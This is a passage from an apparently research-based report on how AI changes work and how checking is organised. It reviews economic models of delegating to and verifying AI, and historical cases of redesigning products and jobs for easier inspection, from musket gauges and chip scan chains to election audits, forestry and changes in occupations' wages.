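Demirer and colleagues also show how a chain might let a firm hire a less skilled worker. In one of their examples, a short step needs a skill level of 5, a longer one needs a level of 2, and wages are proportional to skill. With poor AI, the firm employs a different worker for each step, at a total cost of 18. As AI improves, the firm first uses it only for the low-skill step. Once AI quality passes about 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, the cheapest arrangement is a single chain overseen by one worker with a skill level of 2. The cost is about 12.5 at that point and falls to 2 when the AI is perfect. A small improvement in AI can therefore cause a sudden reorganisation after a long period of modest gains.

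An employer short of specialists would hope for this outcome, but it depends on a strong assumption. Demirer and colleagues set the skill needed to oversee a chain equal to the skill needed to oversee its last step. At a quality of 0.77, AI gets the high-skill step right only about 21% of the time and the whole chain right about 16% of the time. The overseer must therefore reject roughly five results out of six, mostly because of faults in a step that she is not trained to do. The model shows what a firm gains if a less specialised person can judge the final output, but it doesn't test whether she can.

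Merging steps can also increase the skill a job requires. In another of their examples, two jobs with a skill level of 3 become one job with a level of 4, because one person now has to manage AI on both steps.

### What the data on chains show

Demirer and colleagues test three predictions using O*NET, a US database that lists about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations. They combine it with human ratings of which tasks AI could speed up, and with records of what people used Anthropic's Claude for. O*NET does not put tasks in order, so they ask GPT-5-mini to arrange each occupation's tasks in a plausible sequence.

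The first prediction was that the tasks people do with AI would be next to each other. The average run of these tasks was 1.45 tasks long, clearly longer than in 1,000 random reorderings. An average that low also means that many "chains" were single tasks.

They then predicted that AI would be used less in occupations where the suitable tasks are scattered. Their index of scatter reaches its maximum of 1 when none of an occupation's suitable tasks are next to each other. Among occupations with equal shares of suitable tasks, a 0.1 increase in the index was associated with a drop of 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points in the share of tasks done with AI. With a stricter definition of suitable tasks, the relationship was not statistically significant.

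Finally, they compared similar tasks in different occupations. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the task immediately before or after. When the comparison was limited to tasks in the same detailed category of work, the gap fell to 4 or 5 points, and using AI for a task two places away made almost no difference.

These results support the idea that the use of AI spreads between neighbouring tasks. They are much weaker evidence about checking, because the data don't record whether anyone checked the output between steps, or how skilled that person was. The data also combine many users' conversations, so they don't show one worker passing several steps to AI at once. When Demirer and colleagues repeated the comparison of neighbouring tasks using only fully automated tasks, which are closer to what the theory describes, the effects were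 smaller and often not significant. They also counted about a third of the tasks matched to Claude conversations as manual, because Anthropic had withheld the details. They do not claim that the relationships are causal.

### Workers who switch all at once

In both of these models the firm decides what to check, but in many offices the worker decides. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study a worker who chooses how often to delegate to AI and how carefully to check the result. Her expected cost is

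(1 − d) × C_w + d × [C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w]

where d is the probability that she delegates and s is her checking effort. C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a the cost of using AI and C_v(s) the cost of checking. AI succeeds with probability p_a, and her checking catches a share φ(s) of its errors. The last term is there because catching an error obliges her to redo the task. A worker may therefore prefer not to look too hard.

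For any given checking effort, a person's payoff changes linearly with how much she delegates, so she does best by delegating always or never. In an example from Huang and colleagues, she succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and AI succeeds at 65%. A success is worth 14 units more to her than a failure, so the 10-percentage-point drop from delegating without checking loses her 1.4 units on average. Suppose she is poor at checking. If the task takes 1.3 units of effort by hand, she does it herself, and if it takes 1.5, she delegates everything and checks nothing.

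A redesign that makes checking slightly easier can reduce quality. With the same figures, consider a worker who does a task herself because it takes her only 1.25 units of effort. As AI errors become easier to spot, she switches to delegating the task and checking the output once she would choose to catch about 22% of the errors. Her success rate then drops from 75% to about 71%, and it doesn't return to 75% until she catches about 38%. She benefits from the switch because she saves effort, but her employer is worse off because it loses more than she does from each failure. Huang and colleagues suggest that an employer who can observe checking could reward it directly.

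Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, using one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. The clinician identified every condition correctly in 17 cases (44.7%) alone and 15 (39.5%) with AI's help, while AI alone did so in 14 (36.8%). Working with AI took about a third less time. By their formula, the clinician caught only about 9% of AI's errors. This fits the model's prediction for a weak checker, but the clinician's results with and without AI differ by just two cases, and Huang and colleagues say the exercise does not validate the model.

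### Saying what is wanted

Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that people would still have to say what they want even if checking were perfect and effortless. Liang treats a task as a series of decisions, some of which are novel, meaning that AI can't reliably guess what the person would choose. Human effort then consists of specifying those decisions, checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces that AI can handle.

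In one of Liang's simulated settings, 30% of decisions are novel, and a task with 1,000 decisions takes about 300 units of effort to specify, 50 to check and 490 to correct. Automatic checks that let AI find and fix all its own mistakes would eliminate the checking and correcting, which make up 540 of the 840 units. The 300 units spent on specifying the task would remain, because a test can reject a wrong answer without showing what the person wanted.

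Catalini and colleagues say that people can use AI safely without fully specifying how it should do the work, provided they can verify the result. Someone still needs to know what result to accept, and Liang counts the effort this takes.

Liang concludes that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, but calls this "essentially bookkeeping" because the model assumes that a constant share of decisions is novel. The simulations use the same assumptions, so they cannot test them. Liang says the conclusion could fail if one general instruction settled many later decisions, or if AI learned a person's wishes during the task and needed to ask less often.

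The model also doesn't distinguish between decisions that need specialist knowledge and those that don't. A shopkeeper can say how her website should look, but probably not which security properties its payment system needs. Repetition also matters. An insurer can reuse one specification for thousands of similar claims, but a research group that starts a new kind of project every month has to redo much of the specifying each time, however easy the checking becomes.

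## Historical cases of work redesigned for easier checking

Governments and firms have sometimes redesigned whole products so that people could check them more easily. Historians mostly study the famous attempts and have written little about failures, such as a firm that found its new checklist useless and went back to relying on a specialist. The famous cases can therefore show that a redesign is possible, what it required and where specialist knowledge was still needed, but not how often redesigns succeed or what would have happened without them.

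### Gauges in the US armouries

At the start of the nineteenth century, no two US Army muskets had quite the same parts. Workers assembled them from pieces that looked alike but needed extensive hand filing before they would fit, according to Invention & Technology's *Robbins & Lawrence And The American System* (1991). *A Pattern To Work By* (1984) reproduces a contract form that required a contractor's muskets to match a pattern musket from a government armoury in their parts, workmanship and value. An inspector comparing the two had to decide which differences mattered, which took much of a gunsmith's knowledge.

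A gauge replaces part of that judgement. It is a piece of hard metal cut to the size or shape of a part, and the inspector rejects any part that doesn't fit it. Major William Anderson Thornton, an army inspector, used a set that Google Arts & Culture displays to check each part of the Model 1841 rifle. Earlier gauges had only one size, so the inspector still had to judge how snug the fit was. The later "go/no-go" kind has two openings, one at the largest permitted size and one at the smallest, and a good part enters the first but not the second.

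The War Department paid for most of this work, which took decades. In 1813 Simeon North won the first contract for guns with interchangeable parts, but he seems to have made only a few hundred such pistols before the department changed the specification, according to Financial History (2023). In 1819 the department ordered 1,000 rifles from the gunmaker John H. Hall, who then spent several years building workshops and machinery at the Harpers Ferry armoury, according to the National Park Service's *John H. Hall*. The American Precision Museum's *Tool of the Month* notes that his first rifles, in 1820, still depended on skilled men with files. By 1827 he could satisfy federal inspectors. David Hounshell's *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984) describes how the inspectors took rifles apart, mixed up the pieces and reassembled them. Fully interchangeable machine-made weapons came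 only mid-century, when new machines were combined with a system of gauges that armoury employees had developed, according to the National Park Service's *Making Guns*.

Hall's machines let him employ unskilled men, and his gauges reduced what an inspector had to know. But somebody had to choose which dimensions to gauge and how much error to allow in each. Suppose three parts, each meant to be 10 mm wide, sit side by side in a slot of 30.2 mm. If the gauge accepts parts up to 10.1 mm, three parts that pass can add up to 30.3 mm and jam. The designer has to set the limit at about 10.06 mm, which an inspector could not work out from gauging alone, however carefully he did it. Gauges also wear, so the armouries needed master gauges to check the ones in daily use.

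Gauges could not test the quality of the metal, so armouries also test-fired barrels with heavy charges. Gauges also made design changes expensive, because a new model needed a new set. The craftsmen lost some of their independence, which Smith (1980), in *Harpers Ferry Armory and New Technology*, treats as part of a wider history of management, morale and local politics at the armoury.

Hounshell argues that interchangeable parts did not make guns cheaper at first. The army wanted them anyway, partly because soldiers could repair a broken musket with parts from another. Singer, by contrast, became the leading maker of sewing machines while its workers still fitted parts by hand. A buyer that cared only about price might never have paid for the gauges used to check that parts were interchangeable.

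### Chips with a way in

An inspector can check a musket part directly with a gauge, but a tester can apply and read signals only at the pins on the edge of a computer chip. Inside, the chip's logic circuits feed results into flip-flops, storage cells that each hold a single 0 or 1, which the tester cannot set or read directly. If the chip contains a 20-bit counter that starts at zero, the tester must wait 1,048,575 clock ticks for it to reach its highest value before checking that it rolls over correctly.

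Engineers solved this problem with scan chains. They add a small switch to each flip-flop so that, in test mode, it takes its value from the neighbouring flip-flop instead of from the logic. The flip-flops then form one long line, along which bits move one place at every tick. A test has three steps:

1. The tester shifts a chosen pattern of bits into the chain.
2. The chip runs normally for one tick, and the logic writes its results into the flip-flops.
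3. The tester shifts those results out and compares them with the correct ones.

For the counter, this takes 20 ticks to load the highest value, one to run and 20 to read the result, for a total of 41 ticks instead of more than a million.

Without a scan chain, an engineer had to understand the chip well enough to devise inputs that would make a hidden fault show up at the pins. With a scan chain, software can work out most of the test patterns from the circuit diagram and a machine compares the bits, so the person running the machine doesn't need to know what the chip does. The specialist knowledge is now in the software, the rules for building chains, and the fault models, which list the ways a circuit might break, such as a wire stuck permanently at 0.

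The chain makes the chip larger. If flip-flops cover 30% of a chip and the switch makes each of them a quarter larger, the chip grows by 7.5%. In a 1982 survey of design for testability, Thomas Williams and Kenneth Parker put the overhead of IBM's version at 4% to 20%. The switches also slow signals slightly. An attacker with access to the chain may be able to read secret keys from it, so manufacturers often disable it after testing.

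IBM developed its version in the 1970s, and the technique became routine over the next two decades as design software began to insert the chains automatically. The economics were simpler than for muskets because chip makers test their own chips. The company that pays for the extra chip area also saves on testing, so buyers don't have to understand or demand the change. However, the test only shows that a chip matches its design, so it doesn't catch design errors such as the Pentium processor's division flaw.

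### Elections that citizens can check

Anyone who can read and count can check a count of paper ballots. Voting machines took that ability away from some German voters. In the 2005 federal election, about two million people voted on machines from the Dutch company Nedap, which stored the votes only in electronic memory. Polling officials could see that a machine had registered as many votes as there were voters, but not whether it had recorded them correctly. A recount could not have revealed recording errors because it would have read the same memory again.

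Specialists at Germany's national metrology institute had examined samples of the voting machines, but the interior ministry refused to release the institute's reports, citing the manufacturer's trade secrets. Two people challenged an election that used them, and the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* held the use of the machines unconstitutional. It ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

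The court held that publishing the test reports, or even the source code, would not have been enough, since only specialists could evaluate them. It also held that seals, official testing and criminal penalties could not replace the citizen's own check. Its main practical reason was that one change to a program can affect every machine that runs it, while large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes great effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

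Under the ruling, a computer may still count the votes if it also prints a paper record that the voter can inspect before the vote is final and that officials keep for a recount. Voters can also mark paper ballots for a scanner to count. Both designs let people trust the result without trusting the program, because voters only have to recognise their own choices and other citizens only have to count.

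Germany gave up some advantages when it stopped using voting machines, which had made counting faster, helped towns to recruit volunteers and reduced accidental invalid votes. The court gave speed little weight, noting that Germany usually had preliminary results within hours without machines. Manufacturers could have built machines with a paper record. However, *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*, by the National Democratic Institute (an American organisation that supports democracy abroad), reports that the ruling effectively ended electronic voting there and that no moves to adopt compliant machines followed. Germany continued to use hand-counted paper ballots, which had always been easy to check but required volunteers' time.

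### How many ballots are enough?

A paper record helps only if somebody looks at it. In the United States, one ballot often covers many contests, so counting everything by hand takes a lot of work. A risk-limiting audit reduces the work by examining a random sample of ballots. It continues to a full hand count if the evidence for the reported winner stays too weak. The risk limit is the greatest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported outcome is wrong. People often mistake it for the chance that the final result is wrong, according to the MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*.

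In a race between two candidates, auditors using BRAVO, a method from 2011, start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the score by 2s for each vote for the reported winner and by 2(1 − s) for each vote for the loser, where s is the winner's reported share of the vote. They stop once the score reaches 1 divided by the risk limit.

If the reported winner has 60% of the vote, the two multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8. With a risk limit of 10%, the audit stops when the score reaches 10. If the race was really a tie, votes for each candidate turn up equally often, so the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. The score therefore doesn't grow on average, and a theorem in probability implies that its chance of ever reaching 10 is at most one in ten. If the reported winner really lost, a high score is even less likely.

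If the sample happens to match the reported shares, the auditors need roughly these numbers of ballots:

| Reported result | 10% risk limit | 1% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 115 | 230 |
| 55% to 45% | 460 | 920 |
| 52% to 48% | 2,900 | 5,800 |

The formula does not include the number of people who voted, which many people find hard to believe. In *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021) described an imaginary election with about three million votes to 105 US residents. At first, 70% thought such an audit would, or might, strengthen their confidence in the result. After they learned how many ballots the auditors would check, only 44% did. Among the 83 who gave a usable answer, the median preference was to check 6.9% of the ballots, or about 200,000, whereas the audits required between 51 and 2,372. This was a small online sample,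 but most participants had a degree, so general education does not seem to solve the problem.

The people who examine the ballots in the audit only need to recognise a mark, but anyone who wants to know why 115 ballots are enough needs probability theory. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) accepts that trust in a statistical audit seems to require some trust in the auditors' expertise, and adds that the data should be public so that each candidate can enlist experts to check it. This safeguard is reasonable but falls short of the German court's standard if citizens have to rely on those experts. The paper ballots still allow a full hand count, which would meet that standard.

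*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) suggests that officials could choose a simpler audit and count more ballots, after trials that cost only tens of cents per ballot. At 50 cents each, checking 5,000 ballots instead of 500 would add $2,250, which seems a small price for a method that more people can follow. In survey experiments with 2,000 Americans, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues found in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* that the way officials conduct an audit affects voters' confidence much more than what it finds, unless it uncovers exceptionally large errors. This is evidence about what reassures voters, though, and a badly designed audit might reassure them just as well.

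A sample of ballots cannot make up for ones that are missing or altered, so *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) recommends first doing a separate audit to check that the paper trail is reliable enough to show who won.

In *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting*, Gat (2026) tries to reduce the mathematics further. A transparent lottery machine draws a number for each voter. She takes home a receipt that shows this number beside her chosen candidate and numbers from earlier votes beside the others, so the receipt alone does not reveal her choice. Officials then publish every number with its candidate, in lists of about 5,000 pairs that a person can count by hand. Gat accepts weaker protection against pressure to vote a certain way. The scheme still uses risk-limiting audits to check the published lists against the paper ballots, so it moves the statistics to a later stage without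 eliminating them.

States have been slow to adopt risk-limiting audits. Colorado's legislature ordered them in 2009, but the state did not complete its first one until November 2017, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *A new kind of election audit* (2017). As of August 2026, seven states required risk-limiting audits, while thirty-six required traditional audits, which usually check a fixed proportion of ballots, precincts or machines however close the race is.

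### Forests made easy to count

James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes a redesign that went wrong. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber, and therefore revenue, their forests would produce. Estimating this in an old mixed forest took someone who knew the species and the ground. The state chose to measure acreage, yield and market value, according to a summary by the blogger Venkatesh Rao quoted in Amplify Partners' *Portals not enclosures or an ode to legibility*.

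Foresters began by sorting trees into size classes and using tables to convert the counts into volumes of wood. Over time they also replanted the forests to suit the tables, with straight rows of same-aged trees of one species, often Norway spruce. Because the specialist knowledge was now in the tables and planting plans, assistants with little training could do the counting, and a forester could predict the harvest from an office.

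The state paid for the planting, but peasants lost the grazing, firewood, food and medicinal plants that the old forest had given them. The first generation of spruce grew well, which Scott attributes partly to soil that the old forest had built up. Later generations did worse. Scott quotes a German forester, Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production at 20% to 30% after two or three generations of pure spruce. Because spruce takes around 80 years to mature, the problem took about a century to show. The timber counts could be accurate throughout that time without revealing it, because nobody was measuring what happened to the soil.

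Parts of this account are open to dispute. Grazing, cutting and the removal of fallen leaves had already damaged many of the woods that the foresters replaced, so a healthy old forest may be the wrong comparison. Scott also connects the plantations with *Waldsterben*, or forest death, but Germans mostly used that word in the 1980s in arguments about air pollution. Foresters did notice the problem, and by the 1880s Karl Gayer, a professor in Munich, was arguing for mixed forests. The spruce plantations were probably less disastrous than the popular story suggests, but they still show that redesigning work for easier checking can damage things the check doesn't measure, even when the check is accurate.

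### Changing the world to suit the checker

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who works on formal verification, thinks engineers should redesign the world in this way much more often. AI developers usually respond to a difficult problem by building a more complex model of the world. Chlipala proposes alternating this with changing the world so that a simpler model is enough. He suggests measuring complexity by the number of bits needed to describe the world well, and counts a reduction as progress. His main aim is to make systems easier for machines to reason about, but the same changes could also help people with little training.

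One example in Chlipala's *Intelligence depends on organizing* has already happened. Programs that needed information from a website once had to extract it from pages laid out for human readers, and could fail when the layout changed. Many site owners now also offer an API, an interface through which a program can request the same information in a fixed format. Chlipala similarly suggests that cities could give self-driving vehicles dedicated lanes with simpler geometry, which would avoid some of the hardest problems in computer vision.

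Chlipala points out that a series of small improvements may never lead to a much simpler design if the designs in between work less well in practice. The armouries support this part of his argument, because guns with interchangeable parts went through a long period when the designs worked less well, and a government paid for it.

The forests are a counterexample to his measure of progress. Rows of identical spruce take far fewer bits to describe than an old mixed forest, so by that measure the plantation was an improvement. But a plantation removes whatever is hard to count, and a dedicated lane may remove pedestrians, cyclists and older cars. The API, the scan chain and the paper record instead each add a source of evidence and leave most of the original product in place. People can still read the website, for example. Adding evidence looks like the safer kind of redesign, although a handful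 of famous cases can't establish that as a rule.

Like Wentworth, Chlipala acknowledges that a specification may be no easier to write than the system it describes, but he expects better techniques to make the dangerous mistakes avoidable. Much depends on how soon people notice a mistake and whether they can undo it. A city could try a dedicated lane on one route and reopen it to other traffic if it failed. The foresters, however, had to wait decades for a new forest.

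## What happened to jobs and wages when tasks were reorganised

Making work easier to check usually changes the jobs of both the people who produce it and the people who check it. Economists have measured how reorganising tasks affected jobs and pay in factories, in a bank, in trucking and across several hundred occupations. Few of them asked who checked the work, so most of this evidence is only indirectly relevant to checking.

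### From two bootmakers to 113

In his first annual report, in 1886, the US Commissioner of Labor, Carroll D. Wright, drew attention to the "temporary displacement of labor" by machines, as Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, recount. Congress asked for a fuller investigation in 1894, and Wright's department published its *Hand and Machine Labor* study in 1899. Its agents chose several hundred products. For each one, they listed every operation that went into a fixed quantity, by hand and by machine, with the workers, hours and pay. These are the totals for 100 pairs of cheap men's boots:

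| | By hand | By machine |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 83 | 122 |
| Workers | 2 | 113 |
| Hours of labour | 1,437 | 154 |
| Labour cost | $408.50 | $35.40 |

Each hand bootmaker did dozens of operations, while the factory had almost as many workers as operations. A foreman can learn to judge one seam much faster than a whole boot, so narrow jobs probably made checking easier too. But somebody had to divide bootmaking into 122 steps that together produced a sound boot. Labour cost about 28 cents an hour by hand and 23 cents by machine, a rough comparison because many of the hand figures came from earlier decades, when prices were different.

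Atack and colleagues matched the operations in the two lists to see where one hand task had become several machine tasks, where several hand tasks had merged, and where a new task had appeared, such as supplying power. Steam or water drove about half of the operations in machine production, but accounted for only a quarter to a third of its speed advantage over hand production. Much of the rest came from finer division of labour and larger volumes.

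In *De-skilling* (2023), Atack and colleagues used statistical methods designed to separate cause from coincidence, and found that powered machinery reduced the skill that production needed. This supports the traditional account, in which craft workers gave way to semi-skilled operatives, unskilled workers and a small number of mechanics who maintained the machines. The factory still needed specialist knowledge, but from fewer people, who used it to maintain the machines rather than to make each boot.

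The data are incomplete because officials chose the products and could include only those that people had made both by hand and by machine. The agents also did not follow individual workers, so a bootmaker who lost his trade is counted in the hand column, but the data don't show what happened to him afterwards.

### Two floors of a bank

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, studied an American bank, which they call Cabot, that had begun to make digital images of cheques. Cabot was one of the 20 biggest banks in the country and took in 2.8 million cheques a day, according to the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002). The study starts from the idea that computers can replace people in tasks that written rules describe completely, and that managers must then decide how to combine the remaining tasks.

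Downstairs, clerks had typed in the amount of each cheque and checked that the cheques in a deposit added up to the customer's total. Once the bank had images of the cheques, software could read many of the amounts. Autor and colleagues describe how managers divided the remaining work into narrow jobs. Some clerks typed the amounts the software could not read, while others looked into deposits that did not balance.

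Upstairs, another department handled exceptions, which were cheques the bank could not simply pay because, for example, the account was overdrawn, the customer had stopped the payment, or the signature looked wrong. Only one clerk at a time could hold a paper cheque, and the bank had divided the work by type of exception. If a customer stopped a cheque on an overdrawn account, one clerk might deal with the stop and another with the overdraft, without either knowing what the other was doing. Once clerks could work from images of the cheques, managers could give one clerk all the exceptions on a set of accounts. Autor and colleagues conclude that this made problem-solving skills and the ability to see the whole picture more valuable.

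Handling exceptions is largely checking, so the upstairs case shows that better tools do not always make checking a job for less skilled people. The images gave clerks easier access to the evidence, and the bank used that to ask more of them.

The American Prospect (2003) presents the two floors as an example of managers' discretion in designing jobs. This seems partly right, but the floors also did different work. Two exceptions on the same account may be connected, whereas knowing the amount of one cheque doesn't help a clerk type the next. A better test of discretion would compare two banks that organised the same department differently. The law also limited the managers' choices. It still required American banks to pass the original paper cheques to one another, so imaging could not eliminate paper handling.

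### Computers in the cab

A trucking company cannot easily watch a driver who is 500 miles away. He may drive too fast to get a longer break, which wastes fuel and wears out the engine. If he owns the truck, he pays for this himself, so ownership can replace monitoring. But an owner can take his truck elsewhere, and may spend time looking for other loads to bargain for a better price.

In the late 1980s, companies began to install on-board computers in their trucks. The simpler kind, a trip recorder, logged speed, idling and stops. The more advanced kind also reported where the truck was and let dispatchers exchange messages with the driver. A manager could now read a log to check how someone had driven, without sitting in the cab.

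Baker and Hubbard, in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), found that driver ownership of trucks fell as companies adopted on-board computers, particularly on long hauls. Before the computers spread, drivers were more likely to own their trucks on long hauls, where bad driving is costly and hard to observe, and on hauls where the equipment was in demand in only one direction, which leaves less to bargain over on the way back. The 2000 version of the paper also reports that drivers who did not own their trucks drove better with a computer on board.

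*Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003) examines how the two kinds of computer affected whether firms moved goods in their own trucks or hired a carrier. Baker and Hubbard found that between 1987 and 1997, the features that improved drivers' incentives encouraged firms to use their own trucks, while the features that improved dispatching encouraged them to hire carriers, which can combine loads from many customers. In *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (2003), Thomas Hubbard estimated that by 1997 the advanced computers had increased the use of the trucks that carried them by 13%, which raised truck use across the whole industry by about 3%.

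These results complicate Barzel's expectation that separate firms will trade wherever output is easy to measure. A trip recorder measures the driver's conduct rather than the delivered load, and it made employing drivers more attractive than contracting with them. The trucking evidence suggests, though only by analogy, that a tool that records how an analyst works might encourage a firm to employ analysts, while a tool that tests the finished report might encourage it to buy reports from outside.

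Companies also chose which trucks to equip, and presumably began where they expected to gain the most, so some of the change in ownership may have had other causes. The studies are about truck ownership, which is a poor guide to pay because a driver who sold his truck and took a job may have ended up better or worse off.

### When one hard task keeps people out

Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), offer an explanation for why automation has raised pay in some occupations and lowered it in others. They compare bookkeeping and accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over, and some of it was checking. The accounting clerks reconciled bank statements and looked for discrepancies, and the inventory clerks checked whether stock matched its specifications.

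For the accounting clerks, the routine work was mostly less demanding than the problem-solving that remained. For the inventory clerks, it was more demanding than what remained, such as counting, weighing and stocking goods. The two occupations then moved in opposite directions:

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks: number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
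| Real hourly wage | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks: number | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Real hourly wage | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Their model ranks tasks on a single scale of expertise. A worker can do only tasks at or below her level. She also has to do every task in her occupation that a machine does not do, so a single hard task can keep most people out of an otherwise easy job.

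Each occupation has a level φ between 0 and 1. Its expert tasks run from 0 up to φ. It also has θ × (1 − φ) generic tasks, such as greeting customers, which anyone can do and machines cannot. Machines can do all expert tasks up to a level I, which rises as technology improves. They therefore do this share of the occupation's tasks:

min(φ, I) ÷ [φ + θ × (1 − φ)]

Autor and Thompson set θ at 1.5 in their illustrations. An occupation at level 0.6 then has 0.6 units of expert tasks and 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 units of generic ones. As the automation level I rises from 0 towards 0.6, the machines' share of the tasks grows from nothing to almost half. The job still needs a worker at level 0.6, and because machines now do her easier tasks cheaply, she produces more and her wage rises. When I reaches 0.6, the last expert task disappears and anyone can do the job. New workers come in, so employment jumps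 and the wage immediately drops to that of other jobs open to everyone. Employment then slowly declines as automation makes other occupations more attractive to the same workers.

The same technology therefore helps an expert until it can do her hardest task, and then hurts her. The model assumes that when an occupation's output becomes 1% cheaper, customers buy over 1% more of it. Otherwise, employment could fall simply because customers didn't want much more. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that this could plausibly explain the decline in accounting clerks instead. The growth in inventory clerks may also be partly due to the growth of warehouses, so the two occupations illustrate the theory but don't test it well.

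### Measuring expertise by counting rare words

To test the theory more widely, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise in thousands of tasks by the rarity of the words in their descriptions, without judging what the tasks involved. Specialists coin words for things that they often discuss and other people rarely do. Economists say "elasticity" to each other, for example, but would need a whole sentence to convey the idea to a stranger. A task description that cannot avoid rare words therefore probably describes expert work.

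A guide to word frequency, based on 60,000 samples of text that American students read, gives each word a score of

10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

where U is how often the word appears per million words, adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" roughly a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtract the score from 100, so that rarer words indicate more expertise, and average the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation. They also use a list of 3,000 words that fourth-graders know, since the method would otherwise treat "mop" as specialist vocabulary.

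Occupations that scored one standard deviation (a measure of the spread between occupations) higher on the scale paid about 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018. Part of this relationship remained after allowing for workers' education.

Some of the measure's scores are also odd. Dental assistants score 2.11 standard deviations above average and electricians only 0.91, yet dental assistants earned about $13 an hour and electricians about $22, averaged over the two years. Executives score too low because their job descriptions are full of vague phrases. These errors should matter less when comparing one occupation's scores over time, since an occupation with unusual vocabulary probably had it at the start as well.

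To track how jobs' tasks changed over time, Autor and Thompson compared a government dictionary of jobs from 1977 with the O*NET database from 2018. The two sources describe the same tasks in different words, so the researchers used software to convert each description into a set of numbers representing its meaning. They treated two tasks as the same if their numbers were close enough, and set that threshold by checking 600 matches by hand. The comparison showed, for example, that file clerks had lost the task of punching data onto cards and gained the task of typing it into a computer.

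### Wages one way, employment the other

Across 303 occupations, changes in expertise and changes in the number of tasks had separate effects. The estimates compare occupations within the same broad category.

| Change in the occupation | Predicted wage | Predicted employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | about 2% higher | about 5% lower |
| Number of tasks grows by 10% | about 3% higher | about 14% higher |

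The second row supports the common view that automation hurts workers by leaving them with less to do, but the first suggests that it also matters which tasks disappear. Removing tasks that are more expert than the occupation's average lowers wages and opens the job to more people, while removing less expert tasks does the reverse. For wages, the pattern also appears when an occupation gains tasks. For employment, nearly all the evidence comes from tasks that disappeared, and the estimate for added tasks is too imprecise to support a conclusion.

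Something else might have changed both the tasks and the wages, so Autor and Thompson added a test based on routine work. They had GPT-4.1 sort the 1977 tasks into abstract, routine and manual ones, and agreed with it on 89 of the 100 they reviewed. About two-thirds of the tasks that later disappeared were routine, compared with a sixth of those that appeared. They then calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks and nothing else, using no information about what happened after 1977.

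Wages rose in occupations where the calculation predicted more expertise and fell where it predicted less. The employment result is weaker, with no significant effect in the full sample. A strong effect appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations that had almost collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, some textile machine operators, and lathe and milling machine operatives. They argue that the model doesn't fit these jobs because it assumes every occupation keeps some tasks that machines cannot do. That is a fair reason, but excluding occupations because their employment collapsed is risky when testing effects on employment. Workers in those four jobs lost tasks without new openings replacing them.

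Wages in an occupation may also fall because it now employs different people. The data could not clearly separate lower pay for existing workers from the arrival of less qualified ones, so an inventory clerk who earned $14.30 in 1980 did not necessarily take a pay cut.

### What this predicts if checking needs less expertise

The following example is an inference from Autor and Thompson's estimates, since they do not study redesigned checks. A hypothetical reviewer's job has ten tasks with an average expertise of zero on their scale. The hardest task, checking technical reports, is 2 standard deviations above average. If a redesign replaces it with comparing each report against a list of requirements, which is 1 standard deviation below average, the job's average expertise falls by 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 standard deviations. The estimates imply that wages would be about 5% lower and employment about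 a sixth higher, relative to other occupations.

The specialist who designs the list used to spend part of her time on simple checks, at 1 below the average for her job, and now spends it writing specifications, at 2 above. The same arithmetic in reverse gives wages about 5% higher and employment about 14% lower. One redesign could therefore open the reviewer's job to more people while leaving fewer but better-paid jobs for specialists. We would expect this if redesign moves the need for specialist knowledge from doing the check to designing it.

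The result changes if a machine takes over the reviewer's check and nothing replaces it. The average of the nine remaining tasks is 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22 standard deviations lower, which alone would raise employment by about 11%. But losing a tenth of the job's tasks would lower employment by about 14%. These effects on employment roughly cancel out, while both changes reduce the wage, by about 7% in total. So a redesign that gives a less specialised person a simpler check should create more openings than one that removes people from the check.

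These figures show the direction and rough size of the effects, but they could easily be wrong for any particular job because they come from four decades of changes in all kinds of tasks. A law requiring a qualified person to sign off the work would keep the job closed to newcomers even if the check became simple. Cheap AI output might also increase the demand for checking far more than anything did in those four decades.

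### Fewer openings for young workers

Inexperienced workers so far seem to be finding it harder to get into the occupations most exposed to AI. If AI mostly removed the expert parts of jobs, they should find it easier. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which pays staff on behalf of other firms. The August 2026 version covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could plausibly do and divides them into five groups.

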